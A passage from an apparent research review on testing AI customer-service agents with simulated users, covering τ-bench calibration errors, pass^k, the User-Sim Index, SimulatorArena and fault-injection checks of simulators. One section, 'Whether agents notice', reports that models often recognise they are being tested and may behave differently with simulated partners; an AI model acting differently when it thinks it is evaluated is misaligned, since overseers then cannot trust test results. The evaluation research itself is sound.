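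*MIMESIS* (2026) reports outcome calibration errors on τ-bench of 6.9 points for MIMESIS-9B (a model trained to simulate users), 13.5 for Osim-8B (another simulator) and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. The people who trained MIMESIS-9B also ran the comparison, so an independent check would be welcome. Still, the result is evidence that a small trained model can do better than a much stronger general one. These errors aren't directly comparable with the 15.1 in *Lost in Simulation*, because the error depends on the agent, the participants and how the researchers sort the tasks.

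None of these comparisons shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, as did Kantharuban and Mueller in their main comparison.

### Several successes in a row

A company that serves thousands of customers wants its agent to succeed consistently, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that all of k repeated runs of a task succeed. Simulator bias compounds in this measure. If the agent's success rate on a task is p with people and p + b with simulated users, and the runs are independent, then the simulation overstates the chance of k successes by a factor of:

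(p + b)^k / p^k = (1 + b/p)^k

The two extreme simulators in *Lost in Simulation* show how fast this grows. The calculation treats all tasks as equally difficult.

| Successes in a row | With Sonnet 3.7 as customer | With Sonnet 4.5 as customer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 76% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 45% | 58% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4% | 11% | 2.7 |

A 13% relative difference in the success rate on one attempt becomes a 2.7-fold difference in the chance of eight successes in a row. The same agent therefore looks almost three times as reliable with one simulated customer as with the other. In percentage points, the gap is widest at three successes in a row, about 14 points, and then narrows because both chances approach zero.

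τ-bench's own scores are higher than this calculation suggests because its tasks are not equally difficult. GPT-4o's average success rate on retail tasks was 61.2%, and 0.612⁸ is only 2%, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and then averages, and easy tasks succeed again and again. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as the success rate raised to the power k. This is a reasonable estimate for a single task, but anyone who applies it to a benchmark's average will get a figure far below τ-bench's pass^k.

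When tasks differ in difficulty, the effect of simulator bias depends on which tasks it affects. In this invented example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Changing the simulator raises average success from 67% to 75.9% in two cases. In one case the whole increase comes from the hard tasks, and in the other a smaller part of it also comes from the easy ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | pass^8 |
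|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 95% | 39% | 67% | 33% |
| Second simulator, helps on hard tasks | 95% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 34% |
| Second simulator, helps on both | 100% | 51.8% | 75.9% | 50% |

The average bias is the same in the last two rows, but pass^8 barely changes in one and rises by half in the other. An error of five points on tasks that nearly always succeed affects pass^8 more than an error of 18 points on tasks that often fail. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users consistently overstated success on the easy tasks in every country, and bias on those tasks distorts pass^8 the most. Regression to the mean explains some of the overstatement, so its true size is unknown.

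### Repeated runs and different people

Yao and colleagues want an agent to behave consistently with different kinds of users who make the same request. But their repeated runs use the same customer instruction, so the kind of user doesn't vary. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are, to zero for the agent and one for the simulated customer. Most of the variation between runs therefore comes from one language model phrasing one customer's request in different ways.

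*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a more careful term for what such runs measure, "outcome consistency", meaning whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing on repeated attempts at the same task under identical conditions. *AgentWorld* (2026) interprets pass^k much more broadly, concluding that an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs has only a 2.2% chance of giving eight users in a row a good experience.

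That conclusion has two problems. The 2.2% comes from τ-bench's estimator, which is right on average over many tasks but very noisy for a single task with ten runs. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance of eight successes in eight runs would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The ten runs also used simulated variations, so the result extends to eight real users only if the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its average rate with those users.

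That average matters most when an agent serves several different customers in a row. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with half of its customers and 50% of the time with the other half, all with the same request. The probability that it succeeds with all of eight randomly chosen customers is 0.7⁸, or 6%. Over thousands of runs, simulators that perfectly imitate only the first or only the second kind of customer would give very stable estimates of 43% and 0.4%, respectively.

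The chance that an agent succeeds all eight times with a returning customer depends on how much success rates vary between customers, as well as on the average. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with half of the customers and 50% of the time with the other half, the chance of eight successes is 43% for the first half and 0.4% for the second, or about 22% overall. If it succeeded 70% of the time with every customer, the chance would be only 6%. The overall chance is higher when rates vary because the failures are concentrated on the same people, which the company may consider worse.

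Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that shows what more runs can and can't do. For M tasks drawn at random from a larger population and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = [variance between tasks + (average of p(1 − p)) / N] / M

Increasing N shrinks only the second term inside the brackets, and shrinking the first requires more tasks. Their framework treats the user's behaviour as part of the randomness within a run, so it accounts for differences between people only to the extent that the simulator reproduces them.

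The same formula works for people if M is the number of different people and N is the number of conversations with each. A single fixed simulated customer corresponds to M = 1. If the success rate on a task has a standard deviation of 15 points across people, 1,000 runs with a simulator that perfectly copies one person will measure the success rate with that person to within about 1.6 points. But that rate will typically be about 15 points away from the average across all customers. One run with each of 1,000 simulated people would estimate the average to within about 1.6 points, provided the simulated people differ from each other in the way real customers do.

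## How simulated users talk and judge differently from people

An agent can succeed as often with simulated customers as with real ones, even when the simulated customers write and complain quite differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues studied these differences by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 human conversations and a measure of how much people differ from one another.

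The people worked from τ-bench's written instructions, chatted until they thought the task was finished, then filled in a survey about the agent. The language models answered the survey too, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of the people.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise a simulator's likeness to people in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

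index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + Eval] / 6

The four D scores describe the customer's messages. D1 covers communication style, such as length and politeness. D2 covers how much information the customer gives and how early. D3 covers hedging and questions. D4 covers reactions to trouble, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach. The calibration error is the outcome calibration error from the previous section. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

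Each D score averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. On a politeness scale where equal rates score 100, GPT-4o scores about 48 (100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3)).

The table shows the scores for people compared with each other and for three of the simulators.

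| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to trouble (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Success rates (100 minus error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Survey ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
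| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators but is 16.7 points below people. About 7 of those points come from communication style, almost 4 from the survey ratings, and less than one from the agent's success rates.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks near the bottom, yet its success rates were as close to people's as those of two groups of people were to each other. Across the 27 general-purpose models, the average of the four D scores has almost no rank correlation with accuracy on success rates (about −0.03). *SimEval-IR* found much the same for simulated search users. A developer who mainly needs the right success rate should therefore look at that part of the index separately, as Zhou and colleagues also advise.

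The D scores also compare averages and mostly ignore the spread around them, unlike the distributional score for traffic. If half the real customers were polite in 30% of their turns and the other half never were, a simulator whose customers were all polite in 15% of their turns would score 100 on politeness.

### What people type

The most obvious difference is length. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1%.

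In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for his name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o began with "Sure!", gave the same details in a full sentence, and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish and GPT-4o needed three. Both customers gave the same identifying details when asked, although Zhou and colleagues present this as a case of simulators volunteering information early. The agent found GPT-4o's order immediately but couldn't find the person's account and had to ask again. The terse format may have caused that failure, or it may have been chance.

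By other measures, simulators do disclose more than people. UserLM-8b included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each turn, compared with 2.6 for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in their first two turns, while GPT-5-mini wrote 43%. If a simulator gives the order number before the agent asks for it, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have asked.

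Simulated customers also sound less or more certain than real ones, depending on the model. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, with phrases such as "if that's okay". UserLM-8b hedged in 3.0% of turns and used words of certainty ten times as often as people did.

The evidence for Zhou and colleagues' claim that simulators never express real frustration is weaker than their summary suggests. They quote a human customer who called a fee "ridiculous", but on the 50-task subset, emotional words such as "annoyed" or "ugh" occurred in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5-mini. In another task, GPT-4o complained of being "cursed with bad luck".

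People may show impatience in ways that a count of emotional words misses. In one airline task, a participant answered the agent's request to confirm some changes with just "No", then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right trip, and told it to add three bags to the open reservation. Counting emotional words would not distinguish these two customers, although GPT-4o was much easier for the agent to deal with.

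The word lists can also produce false matches. The list for changes of approach includes "instead", so it would match a participant who asked for the same luggage "just in red instead", even though that was his original request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the matched reactions followed an error by the agent.

### Higher success with general models, lower with specialised ones

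The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, a simulator bias of about +14 points. With 495 human conversations, the standard error of the human rate is only about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain a gap that large.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to customers who disclose everything, cooperate through errors and never lose patience. That explanation is plausible, but the study measured behaviour and success rates without changing one behaviour at a time. If early disclosure and politeness were the main causes, simulators with more humanlike behaviour should give more accurate success rates, but across the general-purpose models they don't.

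Success rates were lower with all four specialised simulators (UserLM-8b, CoSER-8B, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM) than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated role instructions. Greater realism could also explain the lower rates, since the simulators were trained to resemble users or characters, but the evidence mostly supports Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and HumanLM scored 19.5 on information, by far the lowest of any simulator. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of exact items, fallback choices and conditions, and forgetting one can leave the database in the wrong state however good the agent is.

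Their small size does not fully explain these results. HumanLike-7B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, has an index of 59.8, compared with 69.5 for plain Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at simulating a customer in this benchmark. UserLM's developers trained it on deliberately vague goals, so a detailed τ-bench instruction is unlike anything in its training. It might do better in tests with looser goals.

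More capable models weren't always better simulators either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7, although newer GPT models tended to do better than older ones.

### Kinder ratings

Zhou and colleagues looked closely at the ratings of GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 gave ratings that were on average 1.11 steps higher than people's, or 55% of the scale. Its ratings for whether it would use the agent again were also 0.83 steps higher than people's, on a five-step scale. But it rated the agent's task completion slightly lower than people did.

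Some of the gap in human-likeness may come from the chat window, which showed participants parts of the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, all of which a shop would normally hide. Some participants said this made the agent seem wordy.

Talking like a customer and judging like one seem to be separate abilities. Of the 31 models, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, with a score of 78.3, but had the least humanlike communication style, with a score of 22.1.

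The human score of 97.4 for agreement on ratings is suspiciously high. It implies an average difference of 2.6% of the scale, but individual people disagree far more than that. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed in 78.5% of cases, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9%. The 97.4 may therefore come from comparing group averages, which is an easier test than matching ratings of individual conversations. If so, the index exaggerates how far simulators fall short of people as judges. GPT-5.1 would still rate too high, because that tendency appears in the averages too.

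### The customer's verdict and the database

People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The 70.6% figure can include both τ-bench's mistakes and agent mistakes that the customer didn't notice, so it doesn't measure how often τ-bench misjudged a failure. Some τ-bench tasks have known faults, and an agent can sometimes help the customer in a valid way that the expected database state doesn't allow for. But a customer can't inspect the database. If the agent exchanges a keyboard for the wrong model and says that everything is done, the customer will probably be satisfied until the parcel arrives. A participant has no real order, so no parcel arrives to reveal the mistake.

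Many of the disagreements in the other direction, where the benchmark records success but the participant does not, may be correct refusals. An agent that rightly refuses a refund leaves the database in the correct state and scores 1, but the customer doesn't get the money. The benchmark gave a score of 1 to 81% of the conversations in which participants reported that policy had prevented success and that the agent had explained this clearly.

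Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark's score as orthogonal to the quality that people perceive, but the score does have a weak association with people's verdicts on success (0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both the score and perceived quality matter to a shop, because a customer who is satisfied but has the wrong keyboard will still come back to get the problem fixed.

### A persona prompt that backfired

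To make simulators less polite and less forthcoming, Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
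| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns with hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Reaction to trouble (D4) | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Outcome calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

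Politeness and early disclosure improved, but the change in hedging went too far, and prompting for frustration reduced the number of emotional words. The index fell by 6.3 points.

Almost 4 of those points come from the reaction score, which depends on rare events. The share of turns with emotional words fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, or about one turn in 170. Because the formula compares ratios, that small change lowers the emotion score from 100 to about 70, so this part of the decline deserves little weight.

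The rise in the calibration error is more worrying, since it concerns the agent's results, but 50 tasks is a small sample for measuring it. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's error was 10 points on all 165 tasks but 18 on these 50. Zhou and colleagues say that one small experiment doesn't rule out that prompting can work. The experiment does show that a developer who corrects one habit needs to measure the others again.

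### Who the people were

The human data in the comparison is distorted too. The participants were paid to act out tasks that weren't their own, all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. The researchers also kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged to have good role-play and thoughtful survey answers. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and found 40 good ones, 6 of which GPT-5 had rejected. A filter like this may remove careless or confused customers, whom a shop can't screen out. If so, the success rate with unscreened people might be lower, and the simulators' bias larger.

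All the human conversations were with GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues reran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same, but it is unknown whether people would have treated that agent differently.

### SimulatorArena and the order of assistants

*SimulatorArena* is more favourable to simulators. It contains 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used one of nine AI assistants to get help with a maths problem or to write a document. The workers chose problems and topics that interested them, so their goals were more their own than a τ-bench customer's. Afterwards, they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

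GPT-4o then played each user with the same assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the result. For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level (for maths) or document type (for documents). They then ranked the groups by average human rating and by average simulated rating. With a plain prompt, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. With a profile of the individual user, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

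The profiles also brought the simulator's messages closer to human length. In maths tutoring, people wrote 15.5 words per message, compared with 89.5 for the plain simulator and 23.5 for the simulator with a profile. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.09, while a human one cost $5.33.

These correlations are quite high, given that GPT-4o's ratings correlated at only 0.83 with people's in maths even when it read the real conversations. But the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was trying to reproduce. If a weak tutor led a student to ask for repetition and push back, the profile would describe a student who does those things. The simulator would then bring some of the original tutor's failings into the new conversation, which would probably lower the rating too. This could account for part of the improvement from profiles. A developer testing a new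 assistant also has no such conversations to draw on.

Rank correlation also does not measure how high or low the ratings are, so *SimulatorArena* could be right that simulators rank assistants fairly well even if Zhou and colleagues are right that simulators rate them too generously.

Simulated and human users can both spot a poor assistant, but their ratings are little help in choosing between good ones. The researchers used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants. On document writing, 17 of them received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, while Phi-3 Medium received 5.57. Human workers had also rated the original assistants about equally on documents, except for two Phi-3 models.

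### Planning a trip and buying a monitor

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the widest gaps between simulated users and people. It compares 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study with an AI assistant to 1,856 in which GPT models played the user.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
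| Conversations with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Conversations with no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| User promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Tokens per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| User's own rating of practical usefulness (0 to 2) | 1.57 | 2.00 |

A person who receives a study plan usually just leaves, but simulated users thank the assistant and promise to follow the plan, much as an assistant would acknowledge an order. Simulated users also gave nearly every plan full marks, so their ratings are hardly usable. Human annotators who read the same conversations gave an average of 1.82 for practical usefulness.

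However, the simulated users talked only to GPT models, while people also used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The assistants' replies to people averaged 1,308 tokens, compared with 496 for replies to simulated users. Wang and colleagues compared how people behaved with GPT and with other assistants and found the same broad pattern in both cases. Differences as large as those in politeness and promises would surely remain if the assistants were better matched, but the smaller differences in the study might not.

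Simulated users resembled people on two measures in a shopping study, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Forty people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as a "digital twin" of each person, using a description based on a long survey. People sent 1.9 messages per session and the twins sent 2.1. The twins' decisions about whether to buy also closely matched people's, with a score of 0.9 out of 1.

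The match on buying is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that always bought something would have matched just as well. The tasks asked for a purchase, all the people found something to buy, and the twins bought in 76 of 80 sessions.

The twins and the people differed much more in how they reached the purchase. The twins clicked on more recommended products (1.9 compared with 1.2) and far more suggested questions (0.78 compared with 0.13). The similarity in the order of their actions was only 0.11 out of 1. A person and their twin picked the same product in 1.3% of cases. That low rate may partly reflect how much people's choices vary. Only 23% of people's choices duplicated another person's, and nobody tested whether the same person would pick the same monitor twice.

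The twins also rated their satisfaction with their purchases lower than people did, whereas simulated users in the other studies gave inflated ratings. Yet the twins' written comments were almost all positive, while people complained, for example, that Rufus had got their gender wrong when suggesting clothes. A company using such twins to find out what annoys its customers would miss much of it. The study's introduction and results contradict each other on which group, people or twins, preferred Rufus to ordinary search.

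### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies defining success differently. Studies that test whether readers can spot the simulated user tend to report the most favourable results. In *PersonaForge* (2026), readers correctly told real users from simulated ones 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four readers compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

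These results favor the simulators' writing, but human readers may be poor judges of it. *PersonaForge* used 16 transcripts of each kind, and its readers agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. They also mistook a quarter of the real users for AI. Software can find differences that readers overlook, as the AI-text detector did in the tests by Naous and colleagues. A transcript can also look natural even when the simulated customer gives details earlier than a real customer would.

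The choice of model also matters, even for a single behaviour. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator continuing the same conversations pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

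This simulator did push back, but for a different reason than people do. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the assistant's correct positions and 49% of its incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. People mainly object to being contradicted, whereas the simulator objects to errors, which it can recognise because it is a capable language model. An agent that makes mistakes would therefore get more help from such a simulated customer than from most people. But another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to challenges much as real users did, so a study using one of those could have concluded that simulated users push back realistically.

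The simulators also start with different amounts of information about the person they imitate. Those in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* had only the task instruction. *SimulatorArena* gave each simulator a profile of the user it was imitating, so it isn't surprising that its simulators came closer to matching people.

### Whether agents notice

An agent might behave differently with a simulated customer than with a person if it can tell that the customer is a language model. The evidence is indirect. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi and Yang, 2025) found that language models reliably recognise conversation partners from their own model family and from some well-known families, such as GPT and Claude, and that knowing the partner's identity can change their behaviour. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), language models tried to pick out the AI players in a group game. They did better than chance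 but much worse than people, and many did barely better than if they had called every player human.

Models also often recognise that they are in a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) treats unrealistic simulation as one cause, separate from suspicious tasks. It describes a method in which the model writes the next reply to the opening of a real conversation. The model then thinks it is being tested at a rate close to that in ordinary use. The method covers only a single reply, so a longer test still needs a person or a simulated user to answer the model.

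An agent can also behave differently with simulated customers without recognising them, because language models adapt their style to the text they are given, as *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) shows. This may have happened in *Lost in Simulation*, where Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 52.0% of the agent's turns with simulated customers and 41.1% with people. The agent also asked questions in slightly fewer of its turns with simulated customers (51.8%, compared with 56.3% with people), probably because the simulated customers had already told it more. None of these studies measured whether recognising a simulated customer changes how many tasks an agent completes.

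## Checking simulators and correcting their results

A developer can reject a bad simulator before using it, or use an imperfect one and correct the test score afterwards. Rejecting bad simulators requires a check that scores them lower than good ones. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, from UCLA and Arena (a company that ranks AI models by users' votes), published a test of such checks. They damaged simulated users, one fault at a time, and measured whether the checks' scores fell.

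### Ten deliberate faults

The researchers started with real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things like web apps, games and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each session into a profile of the user, covering their goal, firm requirements, writing style and what would satisfy them. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a newly assigned agent, beginning with the real user's first message. The researchers ran each session twice, once normally as a control and once with a fault.

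They tried three earlier sets of checks, from SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and VISTA (a user-simulation toolkit that Lu and colleagues published in 2026). They had to adapt all three to these sessions, so the results may not fully apply to the originals.

| Fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one chosen agent's errors and praises it more | – | – | – |
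| Lasting grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the original agent did badly | caught | caught | caught |
| Approving broken work | Accepts faulty or incomplete work and moves on | caught | – | – |
| Early stop | Leaves after half as many messages as the real user | – | – | caught |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | caught | caught | caught |
| Changed goal | Wants, for example, a case report instead of a court petition | – | caught | – |
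| Lost requirements | Forgets the firm requirements in the profile | – | – | caught |
| Changed style | Writes formally instead of casually, for example | caught | – | caught |
| Co-debugger | Diagnoses the agent's bugs and proposes fixes | caught | caught | caught |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | caught | caught | – |
| Total | | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Each set contains several measures, and it catches a fault if at least one of them reliably gives the faulty runs lower scores. For each pair of runs, the researchers calculated:

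d = score of the control − score of the faulty run

They counted the fault as caught if the 95% confidence interval for the average d was entirely above zero. They also compared groups of 100 sessions in a similar way.

The three sets miss different faults, so a developer who ran all of them would have caught nine of the ten. The one fault that all three missed was favouritism, which is the most likely to make a developer choose the wrong agent.

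A check can reward a fault, which is worse than missing it. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, the group's combined score was higher than the control group's in almost every comparison, for all three sets. A user who approves everything has few chances to contradict its profile, and the measures from SWE-Together treat frequent corrections by the user as a bad sign. That makes sense for grading an agent, but not for grading the simulated user who is supposed to correct it.

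The researchers also tried the behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' User-Sim Index on five of the faults. Even when every simulated user in a group had the fault, the control group scored higher in only 55% to 61% of comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%.

### Agent ranking, population and individual session

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of checks, which scores a simulator from 0 to 100 at each of three levels.

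At the first level, they test whether the simulated users' reactions put agents in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the work. An agent's satisfaction score is:

satisfaction = (accepts + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + stops)

If a user accepts twice, asks for one addition, makes two corrections and leaves, this gives (2 + 1 − 2) / 6, or about 0.17. The formula counts leaving as a sign of satisfaction, although some real users leave because they have given up. The researchers rank the agents by satisfaction and compare the order with a reference ranking, using Kendall's τ:

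τ = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score for this level averages τ, scaled to 100, with a measure of whether the gaps between agents are the right size.

The population level compares simulated users as a group with real users as a group. It averages four measures:

- the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug or adding a task
- simple statistics, such as words per message and messages per session
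- how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error than at other times
- the share of the information in the conversation that comes from the user

The last measure compares odds. If real users supply a third of the information and simulated users supply half, the odds are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 50.

Group averages can look right while an individual simulated user behaves wrongly, so the third level compares each session with the real session it is based on. A language model judges whether the simulated user kept the real user's goal, requirements and persona. In one session, a man repeatedly asked for an image of a payment card in 8K resolution. The simulated user noticed that the agent's image was only 1920 × 1080 but approved it as good enough for WhatsApp, a concession the real user never made.

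Judging the goal is harder, because people often work out what they want during the session. In another example, a beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel on a topic with unmet demand. He chose alternate history after the agent made suggestions, while the simulated user, talking with a different agent, chose digital mysteries. The new suite classed this as a major change of goal, but VISTA's and SWE-Together's measures gave it full marks. Full marks seem defensible, since the opening request named no topic and the real user might also have chosen differently after different suggestions.

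### How much ten out of ten is worth

The new suite caught all ten faults, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures. Some measures test almost directly for one of the chosen faults. For example, one fault deletes the user's requirements, and one measure counts how many requirements remain. A fairer test would have another team choose the faults.

The rule for catching a fault also favours suites with more measures. VISTA has three and the new suite has eight, counting only its main ones. If each measure independently has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 7% for VISTA and about 18% for the new suite. This doesn't explain the larger effects, but some of the detections only narrowly met the rule.

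Favouritism, one of these, lowered τ by 0.04 in the new suite, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. With SimulatorArena's ratings of the agents, the drop was 0.03 and the interval reached zero. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by about 0.056, more than either drop. The new suite did much better when the researchers used its ranking score to separate groups of simulated users. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the favouritism groups, it accepted 98% of the control groups, compared with 10% for the User-Sim Index.

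Stopping early raised the population score by almost 8 points. The undamaged simulated users talked for longer than real people, so cutting them off brought their session length and mix of actions closer to the real figures. The suite still counts this fault as caught because the requirements measure fell at the session level. But the control scored higher on that measure in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

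Approving broken work had a similar effect. When half the simulated users in a group had this fault, the mix of actions gave the undamaged group the better score in only 17% of comparisons. When all of them had it, the undamaged group always scored better. The undamaged users probably complained too much, because making some of them approve everything brought the group's share of complaints closer to that of real users. A developer who selects simulators by their population score could therefore choose ones with opposite faults that partly cancel out.

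The suite is also poor at picking out individual bad conversations. Across the five faults aimed at the session level, its best measure scored a control conversation above a faulty one 62% of the time. At a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, that measure kept only 10% of the controls, and the other measures kept 5% or 6%.

Reading the conversations may not help much either. Human raters who saw the two versions side by side identified the faulty one 56% of the time, with "unsure" counting as half. This result is hard to interpret because the raters may not have been clear about what counted as a fault. Even when the simulated user had switched from English to Chinese, which is hard to miss, accuracy was only 68%, and the two raters gave the same answer for just 10% of those pairs.

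### Six simulators on the same sessions

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also used their suite to compare six undamaged simulators on 351 real sessions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores at the three levels, which penalizes a low score at any level.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual session | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
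| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Their own, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Their own, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator did best at every level. SimulatorArena's method was best for choosing between agents, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order (τ = 0.67). The researchers' own simulator with Sonnet 5 ordered 26 pairs correctly (τ = 0.44), but a difference of four pairs could easily be due to chance.

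Across the six simulators, the population score has almost no rank correlation with the ranking score (about −0.06). The session score correlates more strongly with the ranking score (about 0.5), but six simulators are too few to establish either figure.

The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions in both those sessions and the simulated ones. If the model tends to mistake politeness for acceptance, the error affects both rankings and may make them agree more than they should. The suite can also use a reference from another source, such as people's direct comparisons of the agents, which would make the test stronger.

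The profiles also present some of the original agent's choices as the user's requirements. In one session, a user asked for speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two. The profile listed those two models as requirements, so a new agent that picked something better would seem to be ignoring the user.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, use a narrower check of whether the simulated user followed its written instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user, which moved the average task score by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken an instruction, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Early disclosure hardly affected the score, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it did less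 of the work that the task was meant to test.

A developer can make this check without recruiting anyone. It doesn't measure realism, but a simulator that fails it isn't even running the intended test.

### Correcting a score with a small human sample

None of these checks makes a simulated score accurate. For that, a developer can test the agent with real people on some of the tasks and use the results to correct the rest. The statistical method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain it for cases where accurate measurements are expensive and predictions are cheap. Here the accurate measurement is a conversation with a person, and the prediction is a conversation with a simulated user. The corrected score is:

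corrected score = S + (H − P)

S is the agent's success rate with simulated users on the full set of tasks. H is its success rate with people on a random sample of those tasks, and P is its success rate with simulated users on the same sample.

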